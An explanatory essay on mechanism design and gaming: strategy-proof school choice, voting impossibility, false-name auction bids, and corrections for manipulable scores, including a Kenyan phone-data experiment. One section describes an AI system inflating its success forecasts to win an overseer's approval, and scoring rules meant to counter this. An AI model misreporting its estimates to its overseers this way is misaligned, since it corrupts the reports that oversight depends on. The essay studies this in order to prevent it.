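A community task force had preferred a different strategy-proof rule, top trading cycles, which lets students exchange their priorities. Suppose Jo has the highest priority at school S but prefers T, while Kim has the highest priority at T but prefers S. Top trading cycles would let them swap, and both would gain. But if Lee also wants S and ranks above Kim there, deferred acceptance can leave Jo at S and Kim at T, because giving Kim a seat at S would pass over Lee. Lee doesn't get S either, because Jo has the seat. Boston's officials objected to trading priorities. They argued that sibling priority exists so that brothers and sisters can attend the same school, and that families should not trade it. The city therefore accepted some missed swaps to respect its priorities.

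Rules that reward honesty may have a further drawback. Under immediate acceptance (the Boston rule), a family that risks its first choice on a popular school reveals how badly it wants that school, whereas an honest ranking records only the order of its preferences. Sönmez acknowledges later work showing that the Boston rule can be more efficient than deferred acceptance in certain environments, although his own laboratory experiment with Yan Chen had favoured deferred acceptance.

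The guarantee is also easy to lose in practice. The proof assumes that students can list as many schools as they like. When New York adopted deferred acceptance for its high schools in 2003, it told students to list their true preferences but let them list no more than 12 schools. A student whose 12 favourites are all hard to get into has a reason to replace one with a safer school. The guarantee also covers only students. Where schools make choices of their own, no rule that respects both sides' preferences in the way deferred acceptance does can be strategy-proof for the schools.

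### Why voting is harder

Elections have no comparable way to remove the incentive to vote dishonestly. Suppose nine people vote for one of three options, and ties go to whichever comes first in the alphabet. Four vote for A, four vote for B, and the ninth prefers C, then B, then A. An honest vote for C leaves A and B tied, so A wins, but a vote for B makes B win five to four.

Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently, in papers of 1973 and 1975, that changing the voting rule cannot fix this. Their theorem, which *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) sets out, applies to any rule that always picks exactly one winner from three or more options without using chance, lets voters rank the options in any order, and allows every option to win under some set of ballots. Such a rule is strategy-proof only if it is a dictatorship, in which one particular voter's first choice always wins.

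Ninjbat (2018) gives a short proof in *A Missing Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem*. A group is decisive if any option that all its members put first is sure to win. A strategy-proof rule under which every option can win must choose an option that everyone puts first, so the whole electorate is decisive. Ninjbat then shrinks this group until it contains one person, whose first choice always wins.

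The shrinking depends on a test for decisiveness. Suppose that option a wins even though only the members of some group rank it first and everyone else ranks it last. No outsider can make a lose by changing ballots, because otherwise an outsider who really ranks a last would gain by doing so, and the rule would not be strategy-proof. Nor can a member make a lose by reordering the other options while keeping a first, since that member would do better to submit the old ballot. So the group can always secure a by ranking it first, and a similar argument using a third option shows that the group can secure any other option too.

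Now suppose a decisive group has two or more members, one of whom is Ida. Ida and everyone outside the group put a first and b last, while the rest of the group put b first and a last. Ninjbat shows that the winner must be a or b. If b wins, the rest of the group have prevailed against everybody else, so they are decisive without Ida. If a wins, suppose the other voters change their ballots one at a time until they all put a third option, c, first and a last. If the winner changed at any step, some voter could gain by lying, so a keeps winning. Ida then gets a against everyone else's wishes, so she is decisive alone. Either way there is a smaller decisive group, and repeating the step leads to a dictator.

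With only two options the argument fails, and majority voting is strategy-proof because voting for the option you like less can never help you. The theorem also assumes that participants might rank the outcomes in any order, which is not true of auctions or school assignment. A bidder always prefers to pay less, and in the school model a student cares only about his or her own seat. The preferences of voters choosing a mayor or a site for a power station have no such common pattern.

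Adding chance to a voting rule helps only a little. Drawing one ballot at random and electing its first choice is strategy-proof, but it gives a candidate with 1% support a 1% chance of winning. *Voting with Coarse Beliefs* (2014) recounts Gibbard's 1977 proof that if a random rule is strategy-proof and never picks an option when everybody prefers another, it must choose a voter by lottery and elect that voter's first choice.

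*A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues, 2011) proves that a randomly chosen voter who misreports at random has a non-negligible probability of benefiting, unless the rule is close to a dictatorship or one of the three options almost never wins. Outside those exceptions, profitable lies are not so rare that a designer can ignore them. The classical programme cannot deliver full honesty for decisions of this sort, and the designer has to settle for rules that are hard to game or that people have little reason to game.

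### One bidder under two names

The programme's best-known rule for settings with payments is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction, which extends the second-price auction to several items. The auctioneer chooses the allocation with the highest total of bids. Each winner then pays the amount by which his or her presence lowers the value of what the other bidders receive, measured by their own bids. Honest bidding is always best for bidders who each appear once and act alone.

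Suppose the items are two adjoining plots of land. Ana values the pair at 10 and has no use for one plot alone. Ben values the pair at 8. If both bid honestly, Ana wins and pays 8.

Instead Ben registers as two bidders, and each offers 9 for a different plot. Their combined offer of 18 beats Ana's 10. Without one of Ben's bidders, both plots would have gone to Ana, who values them at 10. With that bidder present, the other participants get a total value of 9, which is what Ben's other bidder offered for its plot. Each of Ben's bidders therefore pays 10 − 9 = 1, and Ben gets for 2 a pair of plots that he values at 8. The seller's revenue drops from 8 to 2, and the land goes to the person who values it less.

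Every bid followed the auction's pricing rule, and the arithmetic is correct. The fault is a model gap, since the proof assumes that each name is a different person. The revelation principle does not close this gap, because it covers only the private information that the designer knows bidders have. Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002), in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, observe that a bidder's private information now includes the set of names he or she can use. To apply the principle in general, the designer would have to ask bidders for those names as well as their values.

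Ben takes a risk, because he bids more under his false names than the land is worth to him. If Ana had bid 15, he would have paid 6 under each name, or 12 in all for plots worth 8. But a bidder can gain from false names without overbidding. In an example from Yokoo and colleagues, a bidder values each of two items at 7 and competes with someone who offers 12 for the pair. If he bids under one name, he wins both and pays 12. If he uses two names and bids his true value of 7 for one item under each, he pays 5 twice, or 10 in all.

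They also proved that no auction of this kind can be both safe against false names and efficient in every case. In their argument, Carla wants only the north plot and values it at 7, Dan wants only the south plot and values it at 7, and Ana offers 12 for both. An efficient auction gives the plots to Carla and Dan. It cannot charge either of them much more than 5, because each could bid just above 5 instead of 7 and still win.

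If Eve replaces Carla and Dan and values each plot at 7, she must win both, and the auction cannot charge her much more than 10, or she would enter under two names. If her true value is instead 5.5 per plot, or 11 for the pair, efficiency requires Ana to win. But Eve can claim to value each plot at 7, win both and pay about 10 for land worth 11 to her. Honesty is then no longer her best strategy, so the auction cannot meet both requirements.

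VCG remains safe when bidders treat the items as substitutes, meaning that a higher price for one plot never makes anyone want the other less. Ana breaks this condition because one plot is useless to her without its neighbour. Unfortunately, bidders like Ana are also the ones who benefit most from bidding on packages.

### Rules that survive false names

The obvious fix is a rule that makes honest bidding under a single name everyone's best strategy. The auctioneer can do this by selling both plots as one lot in a second-price auction. Ben then gains nothing from an extra name, because only the highest bid wins and a second bid of his own can only raise the price he pays. Ana wins and pays 8. But if Ana values the pair at 12 and faces Carla and Dan, who each value one plot at 7, she still wins both plots, although selling them separately would have created a value of 14.

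*Robust Combinatorial Auction Protocol Against False-Name Bids* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2000) presents a rule under which honest bidding remains the best strategy even when bidders can use false names. In simulations, the rule achieved more total value than selling everything as one bundle, but it does not guarantee the best allocation. *VCG Under False-name Attacks* (2019) cites a result that, under reasonable conditions, any false-name-proof auction of m items achieves at most 2/(m + 1) of the best possible value in the worst case. This limit falls from two-thirds for two items to a fifth for nine, though an ordinary sale may lose far less.

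Even this protection covers only the manipulations the designer has anticipated. *False-name-proofness with Bid Withdrawal* (2012) considers a bidder who bids under several names, waits for the result and then withdraws some of the bids. A rule that is safe against extra names may not be safe against this, so the paper defines a stronger standard.

### Rules that look safe as well

Boston's officials also worried that families might not believe honesty was safe under top trading cycles and might keep strategising. A proof that honesty is safe helps only participants who trust it, and people do not always recognise that honesty is their best strategy. However, in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) found that AI agents reported truthfully more often than people did under deferred acceptance.

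The economist Shengwu Li proposed a stricter standard in 2017. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if, at any point where a participant might depart from the honest strategy, the worst result of staying honest is at least as good as the best result of departing. *Impossibilities for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2023) gives a formal definition.

Vickrey's sealed-bid auction fails this test. If the item is worth 10 to Ana and she bids 10, at worst she loses the auction and gains nothing. If she bids 12, at best nobody else bids and she gets the item free. To see that 12 is still a mistake, she has to compare the two bids against each possible rival bid. She doesn't need this comparison in an ascending auction, where the price climbs until one bidder is left. At a price of 6, she gains nothing by leaving, and she can't do worse by staying in and planning to leave at 10. Both auctions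 give the item to the same person at practically the same price.

When students submit their lists all at once, deferred acceptance makes it obvious to some students, but not to others, that honesty is the best policy. Student 1 prefers A and has the highest priority there, so an honest list always leads to A, and no false list can do better. For student 3, who has the lowest priority at both A and B, an honest list may lead to C, while a false list with A first might, with luck, lead to A. Honesty is still the best policy for student 3, but seeing why takes some thought.

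The stricter standard rules out many useful mechanisms. Ferraioli, Meier and colleagues (2018), in *On the approximation guarantee of obviously strategyproof mechanisms*, note that much of the literature has focused on the standard's shortcomings, and work out how close such mechanisms can come to the best solution in certain scheduling problems. *On the Power of Randomization for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2025) proves that in one setting where each bidder wants a single item, no mechanism of this kind succeeds unless it uses randomness. In the proof, an obviously dominant strategy would force a bidder to send the same message for very different values, so the auctioneer could not learn enough to allocate the items well.

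### Designing without knowing the participants

Robust design addresses a different weakness, the designer's reliance on guesses about what participants are like. The designer looks for rules that perform acceptably across a range of possibilities, instead of tailoring them to one guess. *Robustness in Mechanism Design* (Hartline, 2026) compares three definitions of "acceptably", using the example of a seller with one item and one buyer.

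Suppose the seller knows only that the buyer's value lies between 1 and 100. She can set a price or draw one at random from a distribution she chooses. She might want the highest guaranteed revenue, or the highest guaranteed share of what she could have earned had she known how likely each value was, or the smallest possible shortfall from that amount. Hartline's formulas then give three different pricing rules, with these worst cases (revenue is an average where prices are random):

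| What the seller guarantees | Lowest revenue | Lowest share | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1 | 1% | 99 |
| Share | 0.18 | 18% | 82 |
| Shortfall | 0 | 0% | 37 |

To guarantee revenue, the seller charges 1, even if the buyer would have paid 100. To limit the shortfall, she never charges less than about 37, so she earns nothing from a buyer whose value is below that. Each guarantee costs her money in cases that may be far more common than the one she is guarding against. As a compromise, *Robust Procurement* (2025) suggests finding all the mechanisms with the best possible guarantee, then choosing among them according to the designer's best guess about the participants.

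Robust design protects a designer only against the uncertainty she has acknowledged. Hartline's seller, for example, doesn't know the buyer's value but is sure that it lies between 1 and 100. *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design* (2018) also notes that it is not obvious how robust design would help with the complaint that a mechanism is too complex to run.

Robust design also creates a difficulty for the revelation principle. Suppose the designer of Erika and Peter's piano sale knows nothing about their likely values and cannot subsidise the sale. The designer can toss a coin and let the winner name a take-it-or-leave-it price. The winner will shade the price, as both did under the halfway rule. Even so, Hartline reports that this procedure always secures at least half the gains that the best mechanism tailored to their likely values would achieve. When both values are equally likely to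 lie anywhere between 0 and 1, it secures eight-ninths. But if Erika and Peter report only their own values, and honesty has to be an equilibrium whatever the likely values are, no mechanism can guarantee any positive fraction of those gains.

The coin toss does better because Erika and Peter know something about each other that the designer doesn't, and they use it when they name a price. A mechanism in which they report only their own values cannot use that knowledge. In principle, the designer could also ask them to report what they know about each other. The revelation principle would then apply again for a designer who is optimistic about which equilibrium will be played, but the procedure would be far more complicated than a coin toss.

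An advocate of the classical view can accept this result, since the designer of the coin-toss rule intends the winner to name a profitable price. Incentive compatibility then means that the designer has correctly predicted how people will misreport, rather than that they report truthfully.

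## The case for predicting manipulation and correcting for it

A designer who can predict how people will misreport can correct for it. Lenders, search engines and welfare agencies judge people by behaviour that those people can change, and they can seldom arrange payments that would make weak applicants willing to reveal their weakness. On this view, the designer should estimate how hard manipulation is for participants, calculate how they will respond to each rule she might publish, and choose the rule that works best given those responses.

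Many organisations instead drop any measure that people could manipulate. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) argue in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* that this throws away useful information, because people can alter most behaviour with some effort or expense. Other organisations keep the rule secret and refit it when it stops working, but people may work it out anyway, and European data protection law requires organisations to explain the logic of automated decisions. A designer who has allowed for manipulation can publish the rule and does not have to find out who gamed it.

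Machine-learning researchers call this approach strategic classification, the title of a 2016 paper by Moritz Hardt and three colleagues. The designer publishes a rule, and participants then respond to it. Suppose a lender wants to approve everyone whose true measure is at least 10. Approval is worth 6 to an applicant, and each point of inflation costs 3, so nobody will add more than 2 points. If the lender sets the bar at 12, applicants with a true measure of 10 or more can reach it, and the rest will not try. She decides correctly about everyone, even though many of the measures she sees are inflated. However, applicants between 10 and 12 have to inflate their measure to get a loan they deserve.

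The calculation is harder with many measures and complicated costs. According to Björkegren and colleagues, Hardt's group proved that finding even a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard in general, so no known method can do it in a reasonable time for large problems. Hardt's group also gave a fast method for certain kinds of cost.

### Correcting a published score

In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) show how to correct for manipulation when a score is a weighted sum of measures. A statistician fits a model to data from people who had no reason to manipulate it, because nobody was using it to judge them. After she publishes the model, new participants weigh the benefit of a higher score against the effort and expense of manipulation. Hennessy and Goodhart assume that manipulation does not change the outcome she is trying to predict.

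Suppose a lender finds in old phone records that the loan a person can repay is 1 + 2x, where x is the number of calls they make on an average day. A new applicant can add a calls a day at a cost of 4a²/2, in the same units as the loan. The 4 is the cost parameter, and the square makes each further call cost more than the last. The extra calls raise the score by 2a, so the applicant chooses a to maximize 2a − 2a². The marginal benefit is 2 and the marginal cost is 4a, so the best choice is a = 0.5. This raises the score by 1 and costs the applicant 0.5.

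Someone who really makes 3 calls a day can repay 7, but now shows 3.5 calls and scores 8. Every other applicant's score is also 1 too high, because the best amount of manipulation does not depend on how many calls an applicant really makes. The lender can therefore restore accuracy by lowering the intercept from 1 to 0, which gives this applicant a score of 2 × 3.5 = 7.

Lowering the intercept stops applicants from getting better scores than they deserve, but it does not eliminate the waste. The slope is still 2, so every applicant still adds half a call and spends 0.5 on it. An applicant who stopped alone would be worse off, because going back to 3 calls would lower their score by 1, to 6, and save only 0.5.

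With a slope b and a cost parameter c, each applicant manipulates by b/c, the score rises by b²/c, and the waste is half of that rise. Halving the slope to 1 would cut the waste from 0.5 to 0.125, but a lender who cares only about accuracy has no reason to give up a good predictor. Hennessy and Goodhart show that a statistician who ignores participants' costs will choose larger coefficients than a planner who counts them. They also find that averaging different models reduces the waste. If one model has a slope of 2 on calls, another has a slope of 2 on texts, and calls and texts are equally costly to manipulate, then either model alone causes a waste of 0.5 per applicant, while their average has a slope of 1 on each and causes a waste of 0.25.

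The right correction depends on the kind of cost that manipulation carries. For financial statements, Hennessy and Goodhart think the cost may depend on the percentage by which someone inflates a figure. People with larger figures then add more to them, so the statistician has to lower the slope instead of the intercept. If the clean slope is 3 and the cost parameter is 4, she should publish a slope of 2. Everyone then inflates their figure by half, which brings the effective slope back to 2 × 1.5 = 3. For other kinds of cost, they suggest testing several sets of candidate coefficients. For each set, the statistician alters the old data as people would have altered it under those coefficients, then checks how well the coefficients predict the known outcomes. She keeps the set that predicts best.

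All of this requires the designer to know the costs. If the cost parameter in the lender's example is actually 2, applicants add a whole call, scores rise by 2, and lowering the intercept by 1 leaves every score 1 too high. That mistake is fairly easy to fix, because applicants are still ranked correctly and the lender will see the error when loans come due.

Differences between applicants are harder to correct for. Suppose the cost parameter is 4 for half of them and 2 for the other half, so scores rise by 1 in the first group and by 2 in the second. Lowering the intercept by 1.5 corrects the average but leaves the first group 0.5 too low and the second 0.5 too high. The lender cannot tell which of two applicants with the same score is better, as with the uneven boosts in the earlier variance example.

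### When participants differ in gaming ability

In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) ask what a designer should do when participants differ, as in their earlier *Muddled Information*, in both natural level (their behaviour when nobody is judging them) and gaming ability. The designer wants her decision to match the natural level. She sees the natural level plus manipulation, which equals the participant's gaming ability times the slope of her rule (and times a constant, set to 1 here). A steeper rule therefore adds more manipulation to the data.

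Suppose that natural level and gaming ability each have a variance of 1 and are unrelated. With a slope of b, and an intercept that keeps the average right, the designer's mean squared error is (1 − b)² + b⁴. The first term is the error from giving the natural level too little weight, and the second is the error from gaming. If she refitted her rule to the data it produced, the new slope would be 1/(1 + b²). These formulas give the following results:

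| What the designer does | Slope | Mean squared error | Slope that best fits the resulting data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the data | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Uses the slope from clean data | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Refits until the slope settles | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Commits to the best slope | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.74 |

A designer who relies on the clean data does no better here than one who ignores the data. If she keeps refitting, her slope goes from 1 to 0.5, then 0.8, then 0.61, and settles at 0.68. That slope is the best fit to the data she then has, but she can still improve by choosing a slightly lower one. Doing so barely worsens the fit, while the drop in gaming makes the data noticeably more informative.

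A slope of 0.59 is hard to stick to, because the designer can see that 0.74 would fit the new data better. If participants expect her to switch, they will game more, and she will end up back at 0.68. A bank with many competitors may be unable to stick to such a slope at all, because it would be at a disadvantage against banks that used the same data fully. Frankel and Kartik suggest that the government might intervene in such a market.

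In this example, commitment reduces the error by only about 9%, and most of the improvement comes from accounting for manipulation at all. Commitment can matter much more when the worst candidates are the best at gaming, as when sellers who buy fake reviews also sell worse products. In one limiting case, refitting produces a rule hardly better than ignoring the data, while the best committed rule is almost perfect. The advice can also reverse if the designer values gaming ability itself, as a college might if students who are good at preparing for its test also do well in its courses.

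*Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction*, by Gamba and Hennesy, finds that a lender may do best with a steeper slope when borrowers can only inflate a figure by a fixed amount or leave it alone, and the cost of inflating it varies between them. A moderate slope leads some borrowers to inflate the figure and others not to, which adds noise to the data. If the figure is a strong enough predictor of repayment, the lender can raise the slope until everyone inflates the figure, then subtract the common amount from every score. The score is then as accurate as if manipulation were impossible, although every borrower has borne the cost of manipulating. When the cost instead rises with the square of the manipulation, the paper finds that committing makes little difference compared with refitting.

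### Scores built from several measures

The economist Ian Ball extends the analysis to several measures in *Scoring Strategic Agents*. Participants differ in their natural level and gaming ability on each one. Ball mainly studies an intermediary, such as a credit bureau, that combines the measures into one score but does not control how a lender uses it. If the bureau made every score less sensitive, the lender could undo this by rescaling the scores. Hennessy and Goodhart summarise the result: the bureau's best score underweights some measures to deter manipulation and overweights others so that the score is right on average. Frankel and Kartik report that Ball's result for a designer who makes the decision herself resembles theirs, in that under certain conditions she should respond less to every measure than she would after refitting.

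Björkegren and colleagues simulate a score with three measures, of which the best predictor is also the easiest to manipulate. Manipulation is ten times as hard for half the participants as for the other half, and the designer knows this but does not know who is in which half. An ordinary regression has a mean squared error of 0.25 on clean data and about 4,200 once people respond to the rule. The corrected rule cuts the weight on the easiest measure from 3.01 to 0.29 and raises the weight on the next from 0.10 to 0.50. Its error is higher on clean data, at 7.27, but is 6.86 once people respond. They chose the simulation's numbers to show how much damage manipulation can do.

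An earlier version of their work, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), includes a similar simulation in which the designer gets the costs wrong. She assumes manipulation costs twice as much as it does and ignores how manipulating one measure can make another easier or harder to manipulate. Her error rises from 1.9 to 10.8, but ordinary regression, which ignores manipulation, has an error of nearly 4,000. A rough estimate of the costs is therefore far better than none when manipulation is this severe.

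### The experiment in Kenya

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight also tested the method on real people, which they believe nobody had done before. They worked with the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi, and recruited 1,557 adults who owned smartphones. Each participant installed an app that recorded how they used their phone, including calls, texts, battery level and use of other apps. The app resembled those that many Kenyans use to borrow small sums, in which an algorithm uses the same kind of data to decide how much to lend. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid participants according to what the app inferred about them.

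The researchers first measured how hard each behaviour was to manipulate. In some weeks they paid participants a fixed amount regardless of phone use, which provided data free of manipulation. In other weeks they paid participants for one randomly chosen behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call, and recorded how much that behaviour changed. Participants could alter outgoing calls and texts more easily than incoming ones, and texts more easily than calls. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found manipulation about twice as easy as someone at the 10th.

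In the last part of the experiment, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings a week if the app guessed that they had a certain characteristic, such as a high income. The researchers randomly assigned them either an ordinary rule, fitted to the clean data, or a corrected one. They showed some participants the exact formula, with a calculator for trying out different behaviour, and told others only which characteristic earned the money.

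The two formulas for income were fairly similar. The ordinary rule added 0.625 shillings for each call made, subtracted 0.395 for each text sent, and added 0.065 for each text received. The corrected rule added 0.542 for each call made but subtracted only 0.107 for each text sent, because texts were much easier to manipulate. It ignored the total number of texts received and subtracted 0.121 for each text sent or received in the evening.

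Björkegren and colleagues measured error as the difference between the actual payments and those that participants' true characteristics called for. When participants could see the formula, the typical error across all characteristics was $4.64 under the ordinary rule and $4.13 under the corrected one, a reduction of 11%. Chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference (p = 0.021). For income alone the reduction was 5%, but with fewer than 100 weekly observations for each rule, it could easily have been chance.

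The experiment also measured how much accuracy a rule loses when it is published. The ordinary rule had a typical error of $3.78 when its formula was hidden, and publishing it raised the error by 23%. The corrected rule, when published, had an error 9% above that of the hidden ordinary rule. A lender that has to explain its decisions could therefore avoid more than half of the loss in accuracy by using the corrected rule.

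These results support the method, but the benefit may not be as large elsewhere. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in participants' incomes, so it would have been a poor guide to income even with a perfect correction. In the online appendix to their paper, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) say that they chose characteristics partly because the two methods gave sufficiently different rules. They acknowledge that this tends to select characteristics whose rules are more sensitive to manipulation, so a typical designer may well gain less than 11%.

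The model predicted an error of $4.02 for the published corrected rule, close to the actual $4.13, but $7.78 for the published ordinary rule, far above the actual $4.64. Much of the correction came from allowing for unexplained differences in gaming ability. Without them, the model's predictions of how well the published rules would perform were no more accurate than assuming that nobody would change their behaviour. This fits Frankel and Kartik's emphasis on uneven gaming.

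Measuring the costs took months of randomised payments, which many designers could not afford. As a cheaper alternative, Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people to guess how much Kenyans would change different kinds of phone use if paid. The guesses correlated only weakly with the measured costs (0.30). In simulations, a correction based on the guesses still did substantially better than the ordinary rule for one of two characteristics and made almost no difference for the other.

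### When a forecast also decides

Designers can also correct for exaggeration in forecasts. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, consider an AI system that reports how likely a proposed action is to succeed. An overseer pays it for accuracy under a proper scoring rule, which gives the highest average payment when the report equals the system's own estimate. But the overseer also uses the report to decide whether to approve the action, so the system has a reason to exaggerate if it benefits from approval.

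Suppose the overseer wants to approve only actions with at least a 60% chance of success. Approval is worth 4 to the system, and misreporting its estimate of that chance loses it, on average, 100 times the squared gap between the report and the estimate. If the overseer approves any report of 0.6 or more, a system with an estimate of 0.5 will report 0.6, because it loses 1 on average and gains 4.

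The overseer can prevent this by setting the bar at 0.8. A system with an estimate of 0.6 would lose 100 × 0.2² = 4 by reporting 0.8, which is what approval is worth. At 0.7 it would lose only 1, so it reports 0.8 and gets approval, but at 0.5 it would lose 9, so it reports honestly and doesn't get approval. The overseer approves the right actions, although some reports are false.

Lovén and Tarkoma prove that such a bar exists for every strictly proper scoring rule and every distribution of estimates, provided approval is not worth too much. In this example the limit on approval's value is 16, the loss from raising a report from 0.6 to 1. They also prove that an overseer cannot get both perfect decisions and honest reports from an approval rule alone, because any rule that selects the right actions gives some systems a reason to misreport.

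The overseer still has to know what approval is worth to the system. If it were worth 10 instead of 4, a system with an estimate of 0.5 would also report 0.8 and get approval. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) tries to remove the incentive to manipulate instead of correcting for it, in a related setting where forecasters can influence which action the overseer takes. The overseer scores several forecasters against one another, so that one's gain is another's loss and none benefits from influencing the choice. In a simple simulated environment, training forecasters this way made them more accurate and could eliminate manipulative behaviour they had learned earlier.

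## The case for weaker and less predictable rewards

A designer who corrects for manipulation has to know roughly how much effort or money it takes, and even after an accurate correction, participants still spend that effort or money to nobody's benefit. Some economists therefore argue that if nobody can make a measure good enough, less should depend on it. The designer can attach a smaller reward to the measure, pay a flat wage, or leave participants unsure which measure will count.

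### Rewarding one thing and hoping for another

In 1975 the management scholar Steven Kerr published the essay *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*. His examples included politicians, soldiers, doctors, orphanage directors and professors, and in each case the organisation got the behaviour it rewarded instead of the behaviour it wanted. As Gibbons (2001) recounts in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, Kerr blamed managers' habits of looking for simple standards they can count and giving too much weight to the parts of a job that are easy to see.

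Gibbons adds later cases, including that of Sears, which paid its car-repair mechanics according to the profits from repairs that customers authorised. Mechanics misled customers into authorising unnecessary repairs. California officials prepared to close Sears's repair shops across the state, and in 1992 Sears abolished the commission.

Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, reply that such schemes are often less foolish than they look. Many organisations have to serve two contradictory goals and may have good reason to reward one while hoping for the other. If so, a mismatch between pay and purpose does not prove that the designer made a mistake.

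Kerr had no formal model, and the standard economic theory of the time could not provide one because it assumed that employers could measure and pay for everything they valued.

### When a flat wage is best

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) uses the example of a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of whatever was on the test. Both effects can happen together, because a reward influences what people work on as well as how hard they work.

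Their clearest result concerns a homeowner who hires a contractor. She can measure how soon he finishes but not how careful he is, and careless work is worthless to her. Suppose he is content to work up to eight hours a day, finds care and speed equally tiring, and produces a daily value equal to his hours on care multiplied by his hours on speed. For a fixed fee, he is willing to divide the day however she asks, and four hours on each gives a value of 16. If she adds a bonus for finishing early, only speed earns him extra money. He may now work ten hours, but he spends them all on speed, so the value is 0 × 10 = 0.

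Even a tiny bonus has this effect. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the fixed fee beats any bonus proportional to speed, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. Their result therefore doesn't depend on economists' usual explanation at the time for weak incentives, which was that they insure workers who dislike uncertain pay.

Holmstrom and Milgrom use the model to explain why contracts for home remodelling rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. Commercial construction contracts often include similar clauses, but there buyers can specify and check quality, so a contractor cannot save time by neglecting it. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge another plausible explanation, that homeowners often change the design midway and so nullify any deadline.

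The contractor's case is extreme because any time he spends on one task is taken from the other. More generally, if the measure is exact, the best reward rate is B₁ − d × B₂, where B₁ is the value to the designer of one more unit of measured work, B₂ is the value of one more unit of unmeasured work, and d is the amount of unmeasured work a participant gives up for each extra unit of measured work.

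Suppose a school values a unit of tested skill at 10 and a unit of untested skill at 12, and teachers give up half a unit of untested skill for each extra unit of tested skill. The best rate of pay per unit of tested skill is then 10 − 6 = 4. If the untested skill were worth 24, the best rate would be −2, a penalty for high scores. Teachers who can lower scores with no loss to themselves would then do so, and the school may do best to pay nothing for scores, however accurate the test.

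The formula can also favour a stronger reward. If teaching the tested skill makes the untested one easier to teach, and teachers add a quarter of a unit of untested teaching for each extra unit of tested teaching, the best rate is 10 + 3 = 13. The critics of test-based pay are therefore right only if the two kinds of teaching compete, which cannot be determined from the theory alone.

### How strong the reward should be

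In the contractor's case, the harm comes from the work he stops doing. Gaming can also be harmful in itself, even when it takes no time away from real work. The economist George Baker studied models of such gaming, and Gibbons (2009), in *Inside Organizations*, presents a simple version that he credits to Feltham and Xie.

A participant chooses two actions, a = (a₁, a₂), at a cost of |a|²/2, half the sum of their squares. The value to the designer is f·a = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂, and the measure is g·a = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂, apart from luck. The designer pays a salary plus b for each unit of the measure. The participant increases each action until one more unit would cost as much as it earns, which gives a₁ = bg₁ and a₂ = bg₂. The surplus, or value minus the cost of effort, is then b(f·g) − b²|g|²/2, which is highest when b = f·g/|g|².

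Suppose f = (1, 0) and g = (1, 2). The first action is real work, and the second is pure gaming, which raises the measure twice as fast as real work but produces nothing. The formula gives a best rate of 1/5.

| Reward | Real work | Gaming | Cost of effort | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 per unit of the measure | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 per unit of the measure | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
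| 1 per unit of the measure | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| 1 per unit of real work | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A rate of 1 produces the ideal amount of real work, but so much gaming that the designer and participant together would be better off with no reward. The designer could recover some of her money by cutting the salary, but that would only shift some of the loss to the participant without reducing the total. Similarly, a lender who lowers the intercept of a credit score doesn't stop applicants from making pointless calls.

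Even the best rate recovers only a fifth of the surplus the designer could get by rewarding real work directly. That share is the squared cosine of the angle between f and g, so it depends on how closely the rewarded actions match the valuable ones. If gaming raised the measure only half as fast as real work did, the best rate would be 0.8 and the surplus 0.4. Changing the measure's units does not affect behaviour, because if every score becomes ten times as large, the designer can set the rate a tenth as high.

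A measure's past correlation with value is a poor guide to how much pay should depend on it. Gibbons illustrates Baker's argument with a division's accounting earnings and its parent company's share price. Both rise and fall with the business cycle, so they may be closely correlated. But earnings reflect only short-run actions, so a manager whose pay depends on them has a reason to neglect the long run. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, therefore treats a measure's distortion as separate from its risk, and many design problems as trade-offs between the two.

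### Leaving participants unsure what will count

A designer can make a reward harder to predict instead of shrinking it. Jeremy Bentham proposed this in 1830 for civil service examinations, where candidates who do not know which part of a subject will come up have to study all of it. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) identifies when this works.

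A pupil has ten hours to revise two topics and gains 1.2 marks per hour on the easier topic and 1 on the harder. If the exam gives each topic half the weight, ten hours on the easier topic earn 12/2 = 6 marks, while an even split earns (6 + 5)/2 = 5.5, so the pupil ignores the harder topic. If a coin toss after the revision instead decides which topic counts, ten hours on the easier topic earn either 12 marks or none, while an even split earns either 6 or 5. A pupil who dislikes risk will split the time, giving up half a mark on average to avoid the chance of getting nothing.

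If a teacher knew which topic each pupil found harder, she could give that topic 1.2 times the weight, and the pupil would be willing to study both. But if only the pupils know, she cannot get the same result by letting them choose between two formulas. A pupil who finds the first topic easier would pick the formula that gives it extra weight, earn 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44 per hour on it, and ignore the second. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of published formulas with simple weights can get both types of participant to work on both tasks.

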